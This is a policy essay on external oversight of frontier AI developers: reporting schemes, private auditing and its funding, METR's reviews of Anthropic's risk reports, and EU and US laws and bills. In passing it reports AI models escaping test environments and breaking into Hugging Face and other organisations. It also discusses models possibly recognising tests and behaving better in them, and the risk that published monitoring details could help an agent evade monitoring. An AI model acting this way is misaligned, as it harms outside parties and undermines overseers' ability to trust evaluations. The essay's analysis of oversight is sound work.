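The four steps don't require the outside party to be a government, but the Ada Lovelace Institute gave a reason to prefer one when it asked what existing trackers were missing. Epoch, a non-profit, had compiled data on more than 500 AI models, but it relied on what developers chose to publish, had to estimate the rest, and could not count unannounced models. The AI Incident Database drew on press coverage and users' reports, so it probably picked up spectacular failures more often than small, common ones. Other trackers came out once a year or depended on volunteers who might stop.

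A government can require companies to report the same facts in the same format, so that their figures can be compared. It can receive commercial secrets that a company would never give to a university, and it can ask cloud providers who is renting large amounts of computing power. The institute recommended that Britain start three pilots immediately: a national record of harms caused by AI, regular statistics on computing power, and a request that developers tell the government before starting large training runs. It cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96% of whom agreed that developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

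Computing power was attractive to track because it is much easier to count than talent or data. But it may become a worse guide to AI capability, because by 2030 developers could reach a given level of capability with 10 to 100 times less of it, according to the upper estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The institute suggested that sector regulators and a central body share the work of collecting information. A medicines regulator, for example, already knows the companies that make diagnostic devices and can judge how an error rate would affect patients. But hundreds of products may run on the same foundation model, and a dozen regulators should not each have to question its developer. The central body would deal with those developers, pass on the regulators' concerns and notice when the same fault appeared in several sectors.

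### Reports from developers

By June 2023 Whittlestone was herself calling for more than a customer's access. She and Nikhil Mulani proposed that leading developers voluntarily send the British government "training run reports" on their most powerful new models. Each report would describe the computing power used and the results of capability tests, including tests for dangerous abilities. The developer would send a first version before training, ideally at least a month ahead, then update it during training and before and after release. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a policy manager and two technical experts could run a pilot of the scheme and pass recommendations to standards bodies, regulators and national security advisers.

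Under such a scheme, with a month's notice, officials would have known by late July that OpenAI was about to start a large training run for its September model, but they could not have known from the notice that the model would solve a famous problem eight days after training began. For that they would have needed updates every few days and enough staff to read them.

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a scheme in which only the government would see how a developer trains its models. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own reports. A report on a near miss could warn competitors about a hazard without revealing the model's design. The government body would need tight security, technical skill, the authority to respond, and independence.

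A public monitoring scheme could be voluntary or compulsory. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The Closing Window* supports compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, as well as protection for whistleblowers. It argues that without these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

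Companies that must disclose whatever their tests reveal may decide to test less. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report and penalising those that misreport. This could encourage candour, but overly broad protection would let a company escape responsibility for a danger by reporting it. Requiring companies to run certain tests, as well as disclose the results, would at least prevent them from avoiding disclosure by skipping those tests.

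Some of what governments need to know about AI has no standard measure yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a lack of real-time indicators that would warn of rapid gains in capability. It proposes tracking how much AI contributes to AI research, for example by measuring the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents can complete. Anthropic now publishes figures on a similar question, but it defines them itself, so officials cannot easily compare them with another company's.

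### Watching how people use released systems

Reports on training and testing contain little about what happens once millions of people start using a model. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that much of the risk depends on how people use AI, which tests before release cannot fully predict. They want governments to collect information on which industries build a model into their products, what people do with those products, and what harms or near misses follow.

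Complaints about AI are more valuable when linked to data on its use. Suppose that job applicants with foreign names complain of unfair rejections. Complaints alone might suggest a few careless employers. If usage data showed that most of those employers screened applications with products built on the same model, fixing the model would be the most likely remedy, and a regulator would know which developer to contact. The US Food and Drug Administration already combines doctors' observations of individual patients with data on whole populations, and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it from sale.

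Governments could start by asking for totals, such as the volume of use in each industry or region and how many minutes a model is unavailable each month. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues observe that voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but that the companies on the best terms with the government may supply most of the data.

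More detailed monitoring would intrude on privacy, because people type medical, legal and personal matters into chatbots. Governments could ask users to donate their conversations, or have companies analyse anonymised records and hand over only the results. Companies may object that figures broken down by sector would reveal unmet demand to competitors. Monitoring also needs funding, and Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right.

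Open-weight models are harder to track because anyone can download and run them. A cloud provider can count the use of models it hosts, but no central record exists when businesses or individuals run them on their own machines. A monitor that relied on hosting companies would therefore undercount use of these models, which are also the hardest to control because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

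## The case for private auditors outside government

The reports and usage figures a government might collect are of little use without people who can interpret them, and those people can usually earn far more at an AI company than in a ministry. Governments mostly hire on fixed pay scales, but a private auditor can pay market salaries if its clients or donors cover the cost. It can also specialise in a single kind of risk.

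Private auditors can also examine developers in several countries by the same methods, as the large accounting firms do with multinationals, whereas a national agency's authority usually stops at its country's border. A developer might show a foreign auditor records that it would refuse to show a foreign government. Even within one country, an auditor can see information that competitors would never show one another. In early 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and published the results together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

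The strongest argument for auditing is that some material should not be published. A full account of how a company monitors its AI agents could help an agent or a hacker evade the monitoring, and details of training methods would help rivals. More disclosure therefore cannot fully close the gap between what companies and outsiders know. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with company books. However, a public body could do the same under a confidentiality agreement, so this is a better argument for inspection than for private inspectors.

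### What a frontier AI audit would involve

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for a private auditing industry of commercial and non-profit firms. They wanted to avoid relying on companies to grade themselves, or relying entirely on governments to have the necessary skill and speed. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work or influence if governments and companies adopted the plan.

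Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an AI system pursuing the wrong goal; theft of models or user data; and social effects, such as addiction to chatbots. For each kind, they would check whether the company's claims are true. They would also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, because a company can fully comply with a weak policy.

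The audit would examine the whole company. A model may pass every test and still be dangerous if employees run a version without its safeguards, or if a thief can easily copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw conclusions about the whole.

The more confidence auditors are supposed to provide, the more access they would need. They might inspect a model's internals, training records, minutes of safety decisions and figures on how the company divides its computing power, and they would interview staff. To protect secrets, a few of the auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also analyse documents and pass on only a summary, but the auditors would then have to trust that system.

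Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels because some audits justify much more confidence than others. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so an audit today may catch carelessness and exaggeration but might miss a company's deliberate deception.

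Any audit conclusion would also expire under set conditions. For example, if a company replaces a monitoring system a week after auditors approve it, the approval should lapse automatically. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automated checks on whatever changes daily.

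Developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator. Outsiders rarely see the terms, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The plan would replace these contracts with standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and choose their own tests. Anyone moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not shape the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public might get a summary or a redacted version.

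Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of this talk of verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. A company may have trained its models to do well on the available tests. She would rather see outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Others could then judge the investigators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

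Her argument raises a problem for the auditing plan, because much of an auditor's value comes from reading material it cannot publish. The more an audit depends on confidential evidence, the more the public has to trust the auditor's judgement, so it matters a great deal who chose and paid the auditor.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please the company, even if nobody offers a bribe. The company can replace a harsh auditor with a gentler one, and every auditor knows this when wording an unwelcome finding. The auditor requirement in the White House accord does not solve this problem.

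In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that AI assessors can have subtler ties to developers. Some are former employees who hold shares they cannot yet sell, while others may hope for a job at the company they are examining. Small organisations may depend on repeat contracts from one developer.

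Their remedy is a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Developers would contribute perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, comparable to what large listed companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, move them to a different company after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

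An assessor with a single client risks its whole income when it publishes a damaging report. If five companies contributed equally to a fund that paid the assessor, an offended company could withdraw its fifth of the money but could not dismiss the assessor. The fund offers less protection when all five companies want the same thing, such as a cheaper test. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should recruit the fund's founding members and provide the initial money, so the companies would start with considerable collective influence.

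Other industries have tried to make evaluators' findings depend less on who pays them. An experiment in India changed how pollution auditors were paid, and in the United States an institute funded by insurers crash-tests cars.

Brundage and colleagues also want a programme to accredit auditors, with different tiers and specialities, because changing who pays will not make a bad auditor competent. A non-profit board would oversee the programme as an "auditor of auditors". It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The government would have final approval of the board's standards. The board could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an auditor that was lenient with one client would risk losing all its clients.

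These remedies work only if companies submit to an audit. To encourage this, insurers could charge audited companies less, and governments could refuse to buy from unaudited ones. Koivula and Tlaie concede that insurance may work poorly here because a single AI failure, unlike a car accident, could harm people all over the world at once. They think strong liability laws would have to support it.

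### Dividing the work between public and private bodies

Some auditing may be unsuitable for private firms, even competent, well-paid ones. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the security of nuclear plants. They divided an audit into three tasks: designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and the public body assesses only the auditors.

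The researchers explain the difference mainly by what they call criticality. In their scheme, four conditions call for a public body, or at least for auditors whom a public body appoints:

- a failure could badly harm people other than the company and its customers;
- the risks are uncertain, so there are few settled standards to check against;
- checking the company's claims is costly and intrusive;
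- the information involved would be dangerous or damaging if it leaked.

Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where a few companies dominate an industry. Where less is at stake, efficiency matters more, and the work can go to whoever already has the staff, skills and access. A large number of audits also favours private firms, since a public agency could not do them all.

For AI, this scheme directly involves public bodies in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that let testers see some or all of a model's internal workings. Private auditors could handle tests that only require sending a model questions and reading its answers. They could also audit companies' security and governance, where other industries have plenty of experience. A public body would oversee these private auditors. Stein and colleagues propose funding public institutes and outside auditors through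 a mix of public money and industry fees, and estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the work.

Brundage and colleagues think a private auditor can read confidential material on the public's behalf, while Stein and colleagues see sensitive information as a reason to involve the state. Both can be right, depending on the secret. A private firm under contract can probably keep a training method from a competitor, but a test that shows how to make a new pathogen may be better handled by security-cleared officials.

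The nine cases show how Americans have divided the work of auditing, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the audits were effective. They assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the risk. An industry could have followed this pattern for decades and still had poor audits.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

In a recent case, a company's public account can be compared fairly directly with what a private evaluator concluded from a fuller one. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026), covering February to July. In one section, the company argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, was unlikely. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since the previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),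 a commentary for security specialists.

Most of the section's eight claims fall into three lines of defence: the models probably were not hiding strong capabilities, they probably were not severely misaligned in ways that Anthropic had missed, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes and behave better in them as a result.

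Anthropic gave METR the internal version of its Risk Report, which contained material missing from the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers, who described their work as "relatively lightweight", relied on the internal report alone and had no tests or staff interviews of their own to compare with it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

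The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so a model that tried to cause a catastrophe would probably have failed. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, whereas good safeguards could protect people for longer.

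Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A "low" rating is weak evidence that a model is safe if the same methods might also have given a dangerous model a "low" rating.

Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could have noticed gaps in its argument but would still have trusted one of the three defences too much. The examples did not reverse the overall verdict, which rested mostly on the models' limits, but they made it more worrying that those limits were temporary.

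The public and private versions of the risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

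METR had much better access for the November work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, staffing and computing power. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though different ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Outsiders learned more about Anthropic than they had from the October review, but could check less of the reasoning.

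Preparing for an outside evaluator can also uncover problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of AI tests and found three break-ins by its models. While gathering records for METR in August, it discovered a set the search had missed and found a fourth break-in there. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

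Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A common fund would not address these social ties. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many such evaluators, and that METR has too few people for the job. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the November team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

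METR's published findings are some evidence against the suspicion that it is lenient with the companies it reviews. In a May 2026 review of the research section of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Gyges's other objection, that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke, is harder to answer. Anthropic let an unflattering review appear in October, but it had kept the right to stop it, and if a developer does veto a review, the public may never learn that the review existed.

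## The case for oversight with legal powers

Supporters of binding law object that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, even though it did not use it. An evaluator that works by a company's permission, as Britain's AISI also does, sees only what the company agrees to show, and nobody has to act on its findings. Supporters therefore want officials to have the right to see the evidence and act on it.

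OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soon afterwards, in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and called on EU officials to use their powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman, said incidents like this one "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has again asked Congress to regulate all frontier developers, including his own company, though his proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, as Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

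Others worry that weak oversight could be worse than none. A hospital that hears a model has passed an independent evaluation may ask fewer questions, even if the evaluation was easy. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called this "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) fears a political version, in which a weak law prevents a stronger one from passing.

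### What officials can already do

Officials in Brussels have much wider powers over frontier developers than those in California or New York.

| An official can | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Documents and information on request | Incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours |
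| Inspect | The model itself, including its source code if necessary | Nothing beyond the attorney general's ordinary powers to investigate | No general right to test models |
| Publish | A list of models with systemic risk | Anonymised yearly figures on incidents | Yearly reports from a new state office |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, through the courts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, through the courts |
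| Stop | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market | No | No |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers that the Commission's AI Office gained on 2 August 2026.

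The AI Office first used its legal powers on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent developers a "simple request for information" that was more complex than the name suggests, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it can now learn about a problem from someone other than the company.

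The AI Office sent more pointed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). This is close to a direct test of the case for legal powers. A monitor without them would have had to settle for those documents, whereas the AI Office can fine a company that refuses to answer or gives misleading information.

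The reach of those powers is uncertain because legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and a model can escape from a test long before anyone sells it. The answers are also confidential, so the public cannot yet tell whether the office learned anything important. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

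### How California turns a promise into a duty

California's SB 53 lets companies set their own standards but makes those standards enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

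Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover topics such as how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it protects its models from theft. The state does not set the thresholds, but if the company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because outsiders will rarely see a breach happen.

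How much this achieves depends on how the company words its promises. Imagine two frameworks:

- "We will not release a model that scores above 60% on our weapons test until outside experts have spent 100 hours trying to break its safeguards."
- "Before release, we will apply safeguards that we consider proportionate to the risk."

The attorney general can show a breach of the precise promise with a test score, a release date and a record of the experts' hours. Proving a breach of the vague one would mean showing that the company did not really consider its safeguards proportionate. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones, which they may do if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

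The fine is also small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company required to publish a framework, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. OpenAI probably spent more than that on computing power for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by releasing a model a month before a promised safeguard is ready, and the state proves one in five such breaches. The expected fine for a single violation is $200,000, so on money alone the company would be better off breaking its promise. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so at the same odds its expected fine could be as high as €120 million. Bad publicity would be a further deterrent in both places.

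New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring the two closer together, which they did in 2026. The act gives companies less time than California's to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a third such law, SB 315, in 2026. Its main new feature is compulsory independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. California may also go further. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Newsom set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for a study of a "kill switch" for frontier AI.

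### The bills before Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It borrows California's requirement that developers write, publish and comply with a framework, and adds measures against vague frameworks. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and an auditor would check each large developer's compliance every year.

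The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an evaluator licensed by the department. The evaluator would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough and whether the company follows them. It would have a right of access to unredacted records and staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time. The company could not veto the report, though it could redact the public version.

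If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones would last 90 days and be renewable. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Other breaches would cost up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example, a month of such fines would raise the expected cost of breaking the promise to $6 million, still far less than the $50 million gain.

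The standard evaluators would apply is less reliable than these procedures. Precautions count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking the probability and size of each into account. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes, but at one in a hundred the expected harm is $10 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell these cases apart, so two competent evaluators could reach opposite verdicts.

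On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft is 37 pages long and unfinished, with several penalties left blank.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
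|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Who may evaluate the largest developers | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organisations that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department asks and proves its case |
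| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden | Overridden |

Both bills address disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft would require the danger to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

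Safety advocates objected most to the evaluators and the court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Because the draft would also stop state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, he thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. But he considered the draft's provisions on companies' security, models that escape and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

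Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company circulating a bill shows what it would accept, and that these terms were not good enough.

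After the Hugging Face break-in, House members also unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reported. None of these bills looks close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed that bill as in committee the same month.

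### Costs, ageing rules, secrets and the power to stop

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups, along with some civil society and labour groups, opposed the June draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act. A common complaint about AI regulation is that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions in revenue. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, replies in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill targets "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The figures mostly support him. A developer just large enough to need a licensed evaluator would be spending over $3 billion a year on AI. Even a $50 million audit, the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range, would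 add only about 1.5% to that. The cost would weigh more on a smaller developer that had to hire a compliance auditor, but even that developer would have spent at least $1 billion over three years.

The complaint that rules age quickly is harder to answer, since a fixed threshold for computing power misses a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its threshold every two years but lets them only raise it. Raising it would exempt harmless models as computing gets cheaper, but officials could do nothing about a small, dangerous one. The EU handles this better because the Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, made a similar point about Anthropic's draft, saying that a federal law that overrides state safety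 laws should at least be able to "evolve in time".

Companies also fear for their trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let them require compliance auditors to read sensitive material on the premises without taking notes, and would exempt evaluators' reports from freedom of information requests. These protections are reasonable, but under them officials would learn much more than the public. Leaks would also remain a risk, because a department holding reports on every frontier developer's weaknesses would be a more obvious target for foreign spies than any one company.

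The most serious objection is that a government could use the power to stop a model to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. Hashim, though critical of the company's draft, describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", which makes the draft's insistence on a court easier to understand. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the department's AI specialist but can overrule them, and apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the first order until a final one replaced it. A company could lose 45 days of business on one politician's judgement. But if a court had to hear the case first, it might take weeks to understand a model that is already in use. A short emergency order with automatic review by a judge within days would reduce both dangers, but neither bill provides for one.

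Federal and state governments also disagree about who should regulate. Supporters of a single national standard say that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. But in 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports policy analysts' warning that federal law could limit protections instead of setting a minimum. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill covers a narrower set of laws but has no end date. In return, state attorneys general could receive companies' confidential incident reports and sue under the federal law.

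State laws on frontier safety still differ fairly little, since New York largely followed California. Where states have differed, Congress has learned from them. The compliance duty in the FRONTIER Act resembles California's, and IAPP observes that the June draft built on the audits in the Illinois bill. If Congress had overridden state laws in 2025, it would have had neither model to work from.

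## How AI companies score against their own promises

The case for binding law is weaker if companies reliably keep their voluntary promises. AI companies have made two large sets of promises to governments, at the White House from July 2023 and around the Seoul summit in May 2024, and researchers have tried to score companies on them and on related safety practices. Most of the scores are low, but they are based mainly on what companies have published, so a low score can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without telling anyone.

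### What the companies promised

Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The three-page text does not specify what would count as keeping any of the commitments.

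*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore breaks the commitments' wording into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The table gives the 16 companies' average score on each commitment.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers, including biological, cyber and societal ones | 3 | 35% |
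| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangers and about attempts to get round safeguards | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff | 3 | 17% |
| Reports from outsiders | Reward people who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | Help people recognise audio and images made by AI | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
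| Research on societal risks | Empower safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, and help citizens understand AI | 3 | 35% |

In Seoul, 16 companies made eight further commitments on risk management, accountability and transparency. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments, while others, such as xAI, Mistral and Samsung, had not. The easiest commitment to check was each company's promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks.

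At least four more companies later made the same promise. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), 12 of these 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are on neither list. A rate of about 60% is not impressive, because a company could keep this promise with a document of its own design.

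Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework on 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Index is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. It did not cover the other four missing companies, so some of them may have published since. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models give their frameworks to the AI Office.

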